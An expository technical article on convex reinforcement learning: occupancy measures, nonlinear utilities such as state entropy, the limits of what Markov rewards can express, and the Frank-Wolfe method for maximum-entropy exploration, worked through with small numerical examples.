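# Objectives nonlinear in the state-occupancy measure and convex reinforcement learning

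## What is an occupancy measure, and when is a goal nonlinear in it?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making sequential decisions. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the sum of its rewards. Almost every standard algorithm relies on the objective being such a sum. But some goals concern the whole pattern of behaviour. For example, a simulated driver might have to use each road about as often as a human driver does. A cleaning robot might have to spread its time evenly over a building, so the value of another minute in the kitchen depends on how many minutes it already spends there.

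Convex reinforcement learning studies goals that are functions of the occupancy measure, which is the share of time an agent can expect to spend in each state, or in each combination of state and action. If the function is a weighted sum of those shares, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. Otherwise, the goal is nonlinear, and many of the usual methods no longer work.

### States, policies and return

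The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution $\mu(s)$ and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action. An ordinary MDP also has a Markov reward, a fixed number $r(s,a)$ for each state-action pair.

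A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of choosing each action in each state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Over an endless run that sum can be infinite, so most of the theory discounts: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return is then

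$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the return so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. The main alternative to discounting is taking the average reward per step over a very long run.

A small environment illustrates most of what follows. From a start state, the agent enters the left room with probability $p$ and the right room otherwise, then stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and $p$ fully specifies the policy.

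### The occupancy measure

For a policy $\pi$, the discounted occupancy measure is

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\Big[\Pr(s_0=s,\,a_0=a)+\gamma\,\Pr(s_1=s,\,a_1=a)+\gamma^2\,\Pr(s_2=s,\,a_2=a)+\cdots\Big].$$

The occupancy measure $d_\pi$ is a probability distribution, since its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the run ended after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $d_\pi(s,a)$ would be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at the last step. Summing over actions gives the state occupancy $d_\pi(s)$.

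In the two-room example, the agent is in the start state only at time 0, so $d(\text{start}) = 0.1$. The remaining 0.9 goes to whichever room the agent enters, which gives $d(\text{left}) = 0.9p$ and $d(\text{right}) = 0.9(1-p)$.

Papers differ in small ways here that can confuse a reader who compares them. Some leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, so that their measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, start the sum at $t=1$, although the constraints they then write down are those of a sum from zero. They also give the long-run version, which drops the discount:

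$$d^{\text{avg}}_\pi(s,a) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

Not every distribution over state-action pairs is an occupancy measure. No policy in the two-room example can spend half its time in the start state. The restriction comes from a kind of bookkeeping. Take the discounted sum for a state $s$ and split off the first term. That term is $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. Every later visit to $s$ must come from some state-action pair one step before, so the rest of the sum equals $\gamma$ times the flow into $s$. The result, for every state $s$, is

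$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

These are the flow constraints. For the long-run measure, the starting term disappears, $\gamma$ becomes 1, and the entries must also sum to 1. In both cases the conditions are linear equations together with $d \ge 0$, and the set of solutions is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. It is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. In the two-room example, the polytope of state occupancies is a line segment from $(0.1,\,0.9,\,0)$ to $(0.1,\,0,\,0.9)$.

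The correspondence runs the other way as well. Given any $d$ that satisfies the discounted flow constraints, set

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}$$

wherever the denominator is positive, and choose anything elsewhere. This policy has exactly $d$ as its occupancy measure, because once the policy is fixed the flow constraints have only one solution. In the two-room example $d(\text{start},\text{go left}) = 0.1p$, and dividing by 0.1 returns $p$. Policies that remember their history add nothing to the polytope either. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, cite the classical result: for any such policy, the formula above yields a memoryless one with the same occupancy measure.

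The formula can fail for the long-run version. In the two-room example, the start state's long-run share is zero, so the formula cannot recover $p$. Zahavy and colleagues assign equal probabilities to the actions in unvisited states. Under that rule, the policy recovered from the long-run shares $(0,\,0.8,\,0.2)$ produces $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ instead. Average-reward theory usually excludes such environments. For instance, the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every policy settles into a single stationary distribution wherever it starts, which is false when there are two rooms without exits. Discounting avoids the problem because the first step always keeps some weight.

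### Expected return is a linear function

The link between rewards and visits takes three lines to prove. Rewards are bounded and $\gamma<1$, so the order of summation does not matter:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) &= (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)\\
&= \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\Big]\\
&= \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

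Return is a weighted sum of the occupancies, with the rewards as weights. The same is true of the long-run average reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function under linear constraints. We maximise $\sum r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ over the polytope, then compute the policy from the solution. With a reward of 1 in the left room and 0 elsewhere, the return in the two-room example is $0.9p$, so the best policy always goes left.

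Ordinary reinforcement learning is restrictive in that its objective is always linear in $d$, however complicated the dynamics are and whatever values the reward function takes.

### Goals that are not linear

Now replace the weighted sum by a utility $F(d)$, any function of the occupancy measure. The literature speaks of "general utilities" when $F$ is unrestricted and of convex reinforcement learning, convex MDPs or concave-utility reinforcement learning when $F$ is concave. (Papers that minimise a convex cost $f$ are treating the same problem with $F=-f$.)

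The best-known case is exploration without any reward. Hazan and colleagues ask for a policy whose visits are as evenly spread over the states as the environment allows, and measure evenness by entropy:

$$F(d) = H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s).$$

In the two-room example, $p=1$ gives shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, with an entropy of about 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy is the same at $p=0$. At $p=\tfrac12$ the shares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the entropy is about 0.949, the highest any policy reaches. Equal shares would give $\log 3$, about 1.099, but no policy can achieve them because the start state's share can't exceed 0.1.

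The entropy of the state-occupancy measure is different from the entropy bonus common in ordinary reinforcement learning, which favours random actions. An agent that chooses its steps at random in a long corridor has high action entropy but still spends most of its time near where it began. Occupancy entropy is also calculated from an average over many runs. In the two-room example, the agent visits only one of the rooms in any single run.

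A second group of goals compares $d$ with a target. In imitation learning the target is $d_E$, the occupancy measure of an expert, and two usual choices are

$$F(d) = -\sum_{s,a}\big(d(s,a)-d_E(s,a)\big)^2,\qquad F(d) = -\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\log\frac{d(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}.$$

The first is minus the squared distance. In the two-room example, if the expert goes left 80% of the time and we count only states, it equals $-1.62\,(p-0.8)^2$, which peaks at $p=0.8$. The second is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. It is minus infinity if the agent visits a state-action pair that the expert never visits. To avoid this, *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) adds a small constant to both occupancy measures.

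KL divergence is not symmetric, so the direction matters. With a uniform target over the states, minimising the divergence of $d$ from the target is equivalent to maximising entropy. Hazan and colleagues also consider the reverse, the divergence of the target from $d$, and remark that it may push harder towards full coverage. This is because, as $d(s)$ falls to zero, its term in the entropy, $-d(s)\log d(s)$, also goes to zero, while the reverse divergence contains $-\log d(s)$, which grows without limit. At $p=1$ in the two-room example, the entropy is low but the reverse divergence is infinite.

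Then there are limits on the time spent in a state. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of electric vehicles in Manhattan that must reach their destinations without running down their batteries, while each charging station can hold only so many vehicles at once. They maximise ordinary return subject to

$$d_{\min}(s)\le d(s)\le d_{\max}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

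They argue that this is more practical because a limit on density has a clear physical meaning, whereas the usual approach requires an engineer to invent a cost function and tune it until the behaviour looks right.

Strictly speaking, this problem is still linear. Each limit is one more linear inequality on $d$, and it only cuts a piece off the polytope. Qin and colleagues point out that one could limit a single state by charging a cost of 1 for each visit, and that their objection to the method is the number of such costs when every state has its own limit. The goal becomes nonlinear when one turns the limits into penalties, as Lin and colleagues do:

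$$F(d) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) - \lambda\sum_s\Big(\big[d(s)-d_{\max}(s)\big]_+^2+\big[d_{\min}(s)-d(s)\big]_+^2\Big),$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A penalty of this kind is softer than a limit. Suppose the left room pays 1 per step and the agent should spend at most 0.6 of its time there. The hard limit gives $p=\tfrac23$. The penalty with $\lambda=5$ has its optimum at a share of 0.7, over the limit, and only a much larger $\lambda$ brings the share close to 0.6.

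Zahavy and colleagues list about a dozen problems from the literature that can be written as minimizing a convex function of the occupancy measure. For many of them, including exploring states evenly, no fixed reward has the same solutions.

### Concave in the visits, not in the policy

A function $F$ is concave if its value at a mixture is at least the mixture of its values:

$$F\big(\alpha d_1+(1-\alpha)d_2\big)\ \ge\ \alpha F(d_1)+(1-\alpha)F(d_2)\quad\text{for } 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

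For a convex function the inequality is reversed, and a linear function satisfies both. Entropy is concave. In the two-room example, its value is 0.949 at the midpoint of the segment, while the average of its values at the two ends is 0.325. The negative squared distance, the negative KL divergence and the penalised return above are also concave. On a convex set, every local maximum of a concave function is a global one, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the objective in $d$ cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

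However, an agent controls $d$ only through its policy, and the map from policies to occupancy measures is nonlinear. Hazan and colleagues prove that the entropy of state visits is not a concave function of the policy, using an environment with a start state, two middle states and three end states. The agent goes from the start to the upper middle state with probability $a$ and otherwise to the lower one. From the upper middle state it reaches the top end state with probability $b$ and otherwise the centre one. From the lower middle state it reaches the centre end state with probability $c$ and otherwise the bottom one. If $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the agent stays in the end state it reaches, it spends nearly all its time in the three end states.

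A numerical example shows that the entropy over the end states is not concave in the policy. The policies $(a,b,c)=(\tfrac13,1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac12,0)$ both reach each end state with probability $\tfrac13$, which gives the maximum entropy, 1.099. Averaging them state by state gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$, which reaches the end states with probabilities $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac38$. Its entropy is only 1.082, whereas concavity would require at least 1.099.

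The culprit is multiplication. The chance of reaching the top is $ab$, a product of choices made at different times, and a product is neither concave nor convex in its factors. Ordinary return suffers from the same thing: put a reward on the top state alone and the return is proportional to $ab$. So the trouble does not come from the nonlinear utility. Belomestny and colleagues use the term "hidden convexity" for this situation, in which a problem looks bad in the policy and is well behaved in $d$. (The two-room example is too small to show it, since with a single decision $d$ is linear in $p$.)

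Choosing one of the two policies by a coin flip before the run, then following it throughout, averages their occupancy measures. This is called a mixture policy, and in the six-state environment it reaches each end state with probability $\tfrac13$. The recovery formula turns it into the memoryless policy $(\tfrac12,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$. The middle entry is $\tfrac23$ rather than $\tfrac34$ because the formula weights each policy's choice in a state by how often that policy gets there.

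### Why Bellman's equation no longer applies

Most algorithms in reinforcement learning rest on an equation due to Richard Bellman. It concerns the value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. Dynamic programming uses this to find the best action in each state from the values of its successors. This works because future reward does not depend on how the agent reached the state or on what it would have done elsewhere.

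When $F$ is nonlinear, the value of another step in a state depends on what the agent does in other states. If the goal is entropy, another step in the left room is worth very little when the agent nearly always goes left, and a great deal when it nearly always goes right. That value depends on $p$, a choice made earlier in a different state, so it can't be determined from the left room alone. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, conclude that the value function "is not even well defined" for general utilities, which rules out methods that learn one, such as Q-learning. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, likewise attribute the failure to the loss of additivity. The flow constraints still hold because they describe the environment and don't involve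 the goal.

What most algorithms do instead is to replace $F$ by its local linear approximation. The weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of $F$ at the current occupancy measure,

$$r_\pi(s,a) = \frac{\partial F(d_\pi)}{\partial d(s,a)},$$

and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic*, named them the shadow reward. (Other papers say pseudo-reward.) For a linear $F$ the shadow reward is simply the reward. For entropy it is $-(\log d_\pi(s)+1)$, as Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, note, so it is high in states that the agent seldom visits. At $p=0.9$ in the two-room example it is about 1.41 in the right room and −0.79 in the left. As long as one holds these numbers fixed, Bellman's equation is valid again and any standard algorithm can use them. But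 they belong to $p=0.9$. By the time the agent has moved to $p=\tfrac12$, the two rooms have the same shadow reward, about −0.20, and the reason for going right has disappeared.

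## Why can no fixed reward express some of these goals?

A shadow reward has to change whenever the policy does. In the two-room example, no fixed Markov reward makes the policy with even visits the only optimal policy. How much that matters depends on what we require of a reward for it to express a goal.

### The argument from stochastic optima

Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof that relies on the difference between deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, and stochastic policies, which sometimes choose at random.

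1. Every Markov reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy.
2. Some utilities $F$ have only stochastic optimal policies.
3. So for those utilities, no Markov reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies as $F$.

The claim about Markov rewards holds because return is linear in $d$, a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner of the occupancy polytope belongs to a deterministic policy. One example is enough to prove the claim about utilities. In the two-room example, entropy is maximized only at $p=\tfrac12$.

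The algebra for two rooms is short enough to check by hand. Whatever rewards we attach to the two choices at the start and to the two rooms, the return is

$$J(p)=\text{constant}+p\,\Big[0.1\big(r_{\text{go left}}-r_{\text{go right}}\big)+0.9\big(r_{\text{left room}}-r_{\text{right room}}\big)\Big].$$

This is a straight line in $p$. If the bracket is positive, the best policy always goes left, and if it is negative, always right. The policy with $p=\tfrac12$ is optimal only if the bracket is zero, and then every $p$ is optimal, including the two with the lowest entropy.

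### What counts as expressing a goal?

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in every environment, including the policy with $p=\tfrac12$. So if "express" means only that the desired policy is among the optimal ones, a fixed reward can trivially express every goal.

Banning the zero reward doesn't help. Suppose $F$ is concave and differentiable, with its maximum at $d^*$. Then for every $d$ in the polytope

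$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F(d^*)}{\partial d(s,a)}\big(d(s,a)-d^*(s,a)\big)\le 0,$$

because otherwise a small step from $d^*$ towards $d$ would increase $F$. Read as a statement about rewards, the inequality means that $d^*$ is optimal for its own shadow reward, frozen at $d^*$. For entropy in the two-room example, the frozen reward is about 1.30 in the start state and −0.20 in each room. These numbers are not zero, but every policy earns the same return from them, so they are no more use than zeros.

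The stochastic-optimum argument uses a stricter standard, that the reward and $F$ must have exactly the same optimal policies. A practical reason for this standard is that an algorithm that maximises reward may return any optimal policy, and with the frozen reward it may well return "always go left".

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter requirement that the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so they want the reward to compare mediocre policies correctly too. They also point out that requiring only that a given deterministic policy be optimal is a weak condition, because some Markov reward always meets it. For instance, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. But writing that reward requires already knowing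 the policy, which is usually what we wanted the algorithm to find.

### Where the argument does not apply

The rooms in the running example have no exits, and that matters a great deal. Suppose instead that an agent can move freely between two states, and measure its visits over the long run. The deterministic policy "always switch" gives each state exactly half the time. A reward of 1 per switch has this policy as its only optimum, so a designer who needs some policy with even visits can get one from ordinary reinforcement learning. (With a discount of 0.9, the state where the agent starts gets a share of 0.526 under this policy, and exact evenness again requires random choices.)

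Even here, no Markov reward makes exactly the right policies optimal. An agent that switches with probability $\tfrac12$ from either state also spends half its time in each. That agent uses all four state-action pairs, so any reward that makes it optimal must make every action in both states equally good, which means that staying in one state forever is also optimal, even though it doesn't meet the goal.

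The premise about Markov rewards also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. Suppose an agent starts with equal probability in one of two corridors that look identical. The exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A wrong move leaves the agent where it is, and leaving gives a reward of 1. An agent without memory that always goes left escapes in half of the runs, for an average discounted reward of 0.5. One that chooses left or right with equal probability eventually escapes from both corridors and averages about 0.91, more than any other memoryless policy. So when states are hidden, the only optimal memoryless policy for an ordinary reward can be stochastic. An agent that remembers its last move can try left and then right, which raises the average to 0.95.

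These cases limit the argument's reach. There are also goals that it misses altogether, because a stochastic optimum isn't necessary for a goal to be inexpressible. Add a third room to the example, and let $F$ be minus the squared distance from the occupancy measure of an agent that always goes to room 1. The optimum is deterministic, and a reward of 1 in room 1 picks it out. But look at the other policies:

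| Policy | $F$ |
|---|---|
| always room 1 | 0 |
| always room 2 | −1.62 |
| always room 3 | −1.62 |
| room 2 or room 3, by a fair coin | −1.215 |

Rooms 2 and 3 tie, and the coin flip beats both. No Markov reward gives this ordering, because the coin flip's return is always the average of the other two returns and therefore equals them when they tie.

The example needs three rooms. With two rooms and the goal "all time on the left", the squared distance shrinks as $p$ grows, so a reward of 1 in the left room gives the same ordering. But when the polytope has two or more dimensions, any continuous $F$ must take the same value at two different points. If $F$ is also strictly concave (meaning that a mixture of two different points always has a higher value than the average of their values), the midpoint is better than both, and no fixed reward can give the same ordering.

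A fixed reward can express some nonlinear utilities. For example, the logarithm of an ordinary return is a nonlinear function of $d$, but it ranks policies exactly as the return does.

### Choices that depend on each other

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, reach a similar result using only deterministic policies. They consider a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions up to some fixed length. For each kind of task, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

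One counterexample works for all three. It has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, and Alice wants only those two to be optimal. Under a Markov reward, the best action in one state doesn't depend on which of the equally good actions the agent takes in the other. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies "always action 1" and "always action 2" are optimal too.

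This is closer to the goals of convex reinforcement learning than it looks. Suppose the agent alternates between the two states whatever it does, and ask it to use the two actions equally often over the long run. If it takes action 1 with probability $x$ in one state and $y$ in the other, the goal is

$$F=-\Big(\frac{x+y}{2}-\frac12\Big)^2,$$

which is a concave function of the occupancy measure. Among deterministic policies, its optima are exactly the two that Abel and colleagues call acceptable. The average of their occupancy measures equals the average for the two unacceptable policies, so under any Markov reward the average returns are equal too. The acceptable policies can't both come out ahead.

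Their other counterexample is less interesting because the task distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and a reward should not be expected to capture that difference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) revisits both counterexamples, starting from preferences over outcomes. Abel and colleagues also give a more natural case, a grid in which the agent may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

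They also weaken the standard, which lets a Markov reward express more goals. Suppose that every policy is acceptable except "always action 2". No Markov reward makes the three acceptable policies tie for best without the fourth tying too. But if the three only have to be better than the fourth, without having to tie, a lower reward for action 2 is enough.

For a given environment and task, a computer can settle the matter by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the input. For a set of acceptable policies, the method works as follows:

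- Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy, and of each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
- Look for a reward under which the acceptable policies tie and each of these neighbours earns less by at least $\epsilon$, and make $\epsilon$ as large as possible.
- Return the reward if $\epsilon$ is positive. Otherwise, no suitable reward exists.

The gap $\epsilon$ rules out the zero reward. Comparing neighbours is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one through successive improvements, changing its action in one state at a time, and such a path can enter the acceptable set only from a neighbour.

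Abel and colleagues ran this test on 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no fixed reward could express some of the tasks, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares mean little, because random sets of policies are not typical of what people want from an agent, but the experiment does show that counterexamples are easy to find.

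### Constraints

The optimal policy can be stochastic even when the objective and constraints are linear. For example, with the hard limit of 0.6 on time in the left room, the optimal policy had $p=\tfrac23$, because the limit creates a new corner of the polytope that doesn't correspond to any deterministic policy.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, works through a case with two rewards. The agent starts in a left state with probability $\beta$ and otherwise in a right state, which it can't leave. From the left state it may stay, for no reward, or move right. Moving pays 1 under the main reward and −1 under a second reward, whose expected total must not fall below zero. Being in the right state pays 1 under both. Szepesvári sets the discount factor to zero, so that only the first step counts. If $q$ is the probability of staying on the left, the second reward's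 expected total is $\beta(q-1)+1-\beta$, and the constraint becomes

$$q\ge\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

The main reward falls as $q$ rises, so the best policy takes the smallest $q$ allowed. With $\beta=0.8$ this is $q=0.75$, which gives a main reward of 0.4. Always moving would earn 1 but lower the second reward to −0.6. Always staying is permitted but earns only 0.2.

A natural idea is to add the two rewards with a suitable weight $\lambda$ and solve the ordinary problem that results. Moving then pays $1-\lambda$. If $\lambda<1$ the agent always moves and violates the constraint, and if $\lambda>1$ it always stays. At $\lambda=1$ it is indifferent, so $q=0.75$ is optimal along with everything else. Szepesvári calls the idea "the scalarization fallacy". The right weight exists, and the right policy is among its optima, but nothing in the combined reward singles that policy out. (Methods that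 keep adjusting the weight can still solve the problem.)

Szepesvári acknowledges that stochastic policies have a drawback. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, its owner will struggle to explain or reproduce the decisions. However, a problem with $n$ constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. The best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best stochastic one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known.

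### Several rewards at once

Skalse and Abate generalise the point about weights. They consider $k$ rewards with expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$, and any rule that ranks policies by these $k$ numbers. They prove that if a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the $k$ rewards gives it too. If two occupancy measures agree on all $k$ returns, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have equal returns under the single reward. That reward's return is linear in the occupancy measure, so it must be a weighted sum of the $k$ returns.

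The theorem applies to every utility discussed so far. Let each reward equal 1 for a different state-action pair and 0 for all others. The returns are then the entries of $d$, up to scale, and the theorem implies that a Markov reward can reproduce the ordering of $F$ only if $F$ is an increasing function of a weighted sum of occupancies. The logarithm of a return meets this condition, but entropy and squared distance do not, except in very small environments.

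Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several rules that people might use in practice. One is to maximise the smallest of the $k$ returns. In the two-room example, with one reward for each room, this means maximising the smaller of $0.9p$ and $0.9(1-p)$, which again gives $p=\tfrac12$. They suggest that no fixed reward can express such a rule because the best choice may depend on the rewards received so far, so the agent needs memory. This explanation seems mistaken, because the rule concerns expected returns, which depend only on $d$, and a memoryless policy can produce every $d$ in the polytope. The agent may need to randomise, however. The theorem still holds because its proof doesn't rely on this explanation.

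Another of their rules is strict priority, which uses the second return only to choose between policies that tie on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives a similar rule by assuming that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. General utilities can't express strict priority between two genuinely different returns either, because no real-valued function can represent such an ordering.

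A fixed reward can also fail to capture an agent's attitude to risk. A cautious agent might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total reward before taking the average. Skalse and Abate prove that for $\gamma\ge0.5$, no Markov reward can imitate such a function, because if two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. These trajectories include ones that the environment makes impossible. However, in a tree-shaped environment where each branch ends in a state that gives no reward, a designer can assign any total to each branch. Skalse and Abate reply that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would fail in a different one.

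### Rewards that depend on the whole run

Some of these tasks cannot be expressed because only Markov rewards are allowed. For example, an agent might alternate between two states and have to use a different action in each. A reward of 1 whenever its action differs from the previous one would make exactly the two acceptable deterministic policies optimal, but this reward depends on history.

Letting the reward depend on the whole run does not help with entropy in the two-room example. Ignoring what happens inside the rooms, only two runs are possible. For any utilities $u_{\text{left}}$ and $u_{\text{right}}$ assigned to them, the expected utility is $p\,u_{\text{left}}+(1-p)\,u_{\text{right}}$, which is linear in $p$ as before. Entropy depends on how visits are spread across runs, so no score assigned to each run separately can capture it.

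Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for 17 ways of specifying a goal. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they ask whether the first formalism can express every policy ordering that the second can, in every environment. In one of their examples, the goal is for a certain trajectory to occur with probability at least 0.5, and anything above that is equally good. In the two-room example, $p=0.6$ and $p=0.9$ would tie, while $p=0.4$ would be worse. No utility over trajectories gives this ordering, because expected utility is linear in $p$, so if it is equal at 0.6 and 0.9, it is the same everywhere. This goal is not a concave function of $d$, but $F(d)=\min(d(\text{left}),\,0.45)$ is, and no fixed reward can express it either, for the same reason.

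Subramani and colleagues also show that functions of the occupancy measure are exactly as expressive as functions of the trajectory lottery, the probability distribution over entire runs. The recovery formula turns $d$ back into a policy in every state the agent visits, and the policy and the environment together determine the distribution over runs, including the order of events that $d$ appears to discard. So even a goal about risk is some function of $d$, although that function may not be concave or easy to optimise. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general.

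The equivalence holds only for stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone, using the same rule at every step. Consider an agent with one state and two actions. It could flip a fair coin at every step, or flip once and repeat the first action forever. On average, both policies take each action half the time, so their occupancy measures are identical, but the first policy changes its action half the time and the second never does. No function of $d$ can rank one above the other, but a reward machine, which is a reward with a small finite memory, can. Among stationary policies, Subramani and colleagues find reward machines strictly less expressive than functions of the occupancy measure. Once policies may depend on history, each formalism can express orderings that the other can't.

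## How does the Frank-Wolfe algorithm find a policy that explores evenly?

At $p=0.9$ in the two-room example, the shadow reward favours the right room, so a planner that simply maximises it always goes right. The reward then favours the left room, and the agent alternates between the two forever. In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published an algorithm that avoids this by moving only part of the way towards each new solution.

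The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, or conditional gradient method, maximises a smooth concave function $F$ over a bounded convex set $K$. At the current point $d_t$, it finds the point of $K$ that is best according to the linear approximation of $F$, then takes a step of size $\eta$ towards it:

$$v_t=\arg\max_{v\in K}\ \langle\nabla F(d_t),v\rangle,\qquad d_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,d_t+\eta\,v_t.$$

The new point lies between two points of the convex set $K$, so it is also in $K$. When $K$ is the occupancy polytope, finding $v_t$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the shadow reward. Finding $v_t$ also gives a bound on how far $F(d_t)$ is below its maximum. Because $F$ is concave, it lies below its tangents, so the shortfall is at most $\langle\nabla F(d_t),v_t-d_t\rangle$, the extra return that a best response would earn under the current shadow reward.

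### The algorithm, line by line

Hazan and colleagues build their method from two subroutines, which they call oracles because the analysis does not depend on how they work. The planning oracle receives a reward function and returns a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the best. The density oracle receives a policy and returns an estimate of its state occupancies, each accurate to within $\varepsilon_0$. Starting from an arbitrary policy, the algorithm repeats four steps $T$ times:

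1. Estimate the state occupancy of the current mixture policy.
2. Compute the gradient of $F$ at that estimate and use it as the reward.
3. Ask the planning oracle for a best response.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with weight $\eta$, and multiply all the older weights by $1-\eta$.

The output is the final mixture. Step 4 is an exact Frank-Wolfe step because mixing policies averages their occupancy measures.

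Here is the two-room example with entropy as the utility, starting from $p=0.8$ with $\eta=0.25$:

| $p$ | Reward, left | Reward, right | Best response | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.67 | 0.71 | right | 0.775 |
| 0.60 | −0.38 | 0.02 | right | 0.931 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.30 | left | 0.944 |
| 0.59 | −0.36 | −0.01 | right | 0.935 |

The third step overshoots and lowers the entropy. From then on $p$ approaches a cycle between $\tfrac47$ and $\tfrac37$, where the entropy is 0.940 against a maximum of 0.949. A fixed step of 0.05 gives a narrower cycle, between 0.513 and 0.487, but takes longer to reach it. With steps that shrink as $\tfrac14,\tfrac15,\tfrac16,\dots$, $p$ takes the values 0.6, 0.48, 0.567, 0.486, 0.55 and converges to $\tfrac12$.

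### Why the entropy needs smoothing

The guarantee requires $F$ to be $\beta$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$. Entropy is not smooth for any $\beta$, because its gradient contains $-\log d(s)$, which grows without limit as $d(s)$ approaches zero. A tiny error in the estimated share of a rare state can therefore cause a large change in that state's reward. At $p=1$, for example, the reward for the right room is infinite.

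Hazan and colleagues therefore use a smoothed entropy with a small constant $\sigma>0$:

$$H_\sigma(d)=-\sum_s d(s)\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big),\qquad \frac{\partial H_\sigma}{\partial d(s)}=-\log\big(d(s)+\sigma\big)-\frac{d(s)}{d(s)+\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=0.01$, the unvisited right room now has a reward of 4.61. The smoothed function is still concave, differs from the entropy by at most $|S|\sigma$ (where $|S|$ is the number of states), and is $2/\sigma$-smooth. A smaller $\sigma$ approximates the entropy more closely but requires the algorithm to take smaller steps.

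### The bound and its proof

Suppose $F$ is $\beta$-smooth, and $B$ bounds both $F$ and its partial derivatives. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, Hazan and colleagues set $\eta=\varepsilon_0=0.1\,\varepsilon/\beta$ and $\varepsilon_1=0.1\,\varepsilon$, and prove that it is enough to run

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{10\beta}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{10B}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations. The number of states does not appear, except through $\beta$ and $B$.

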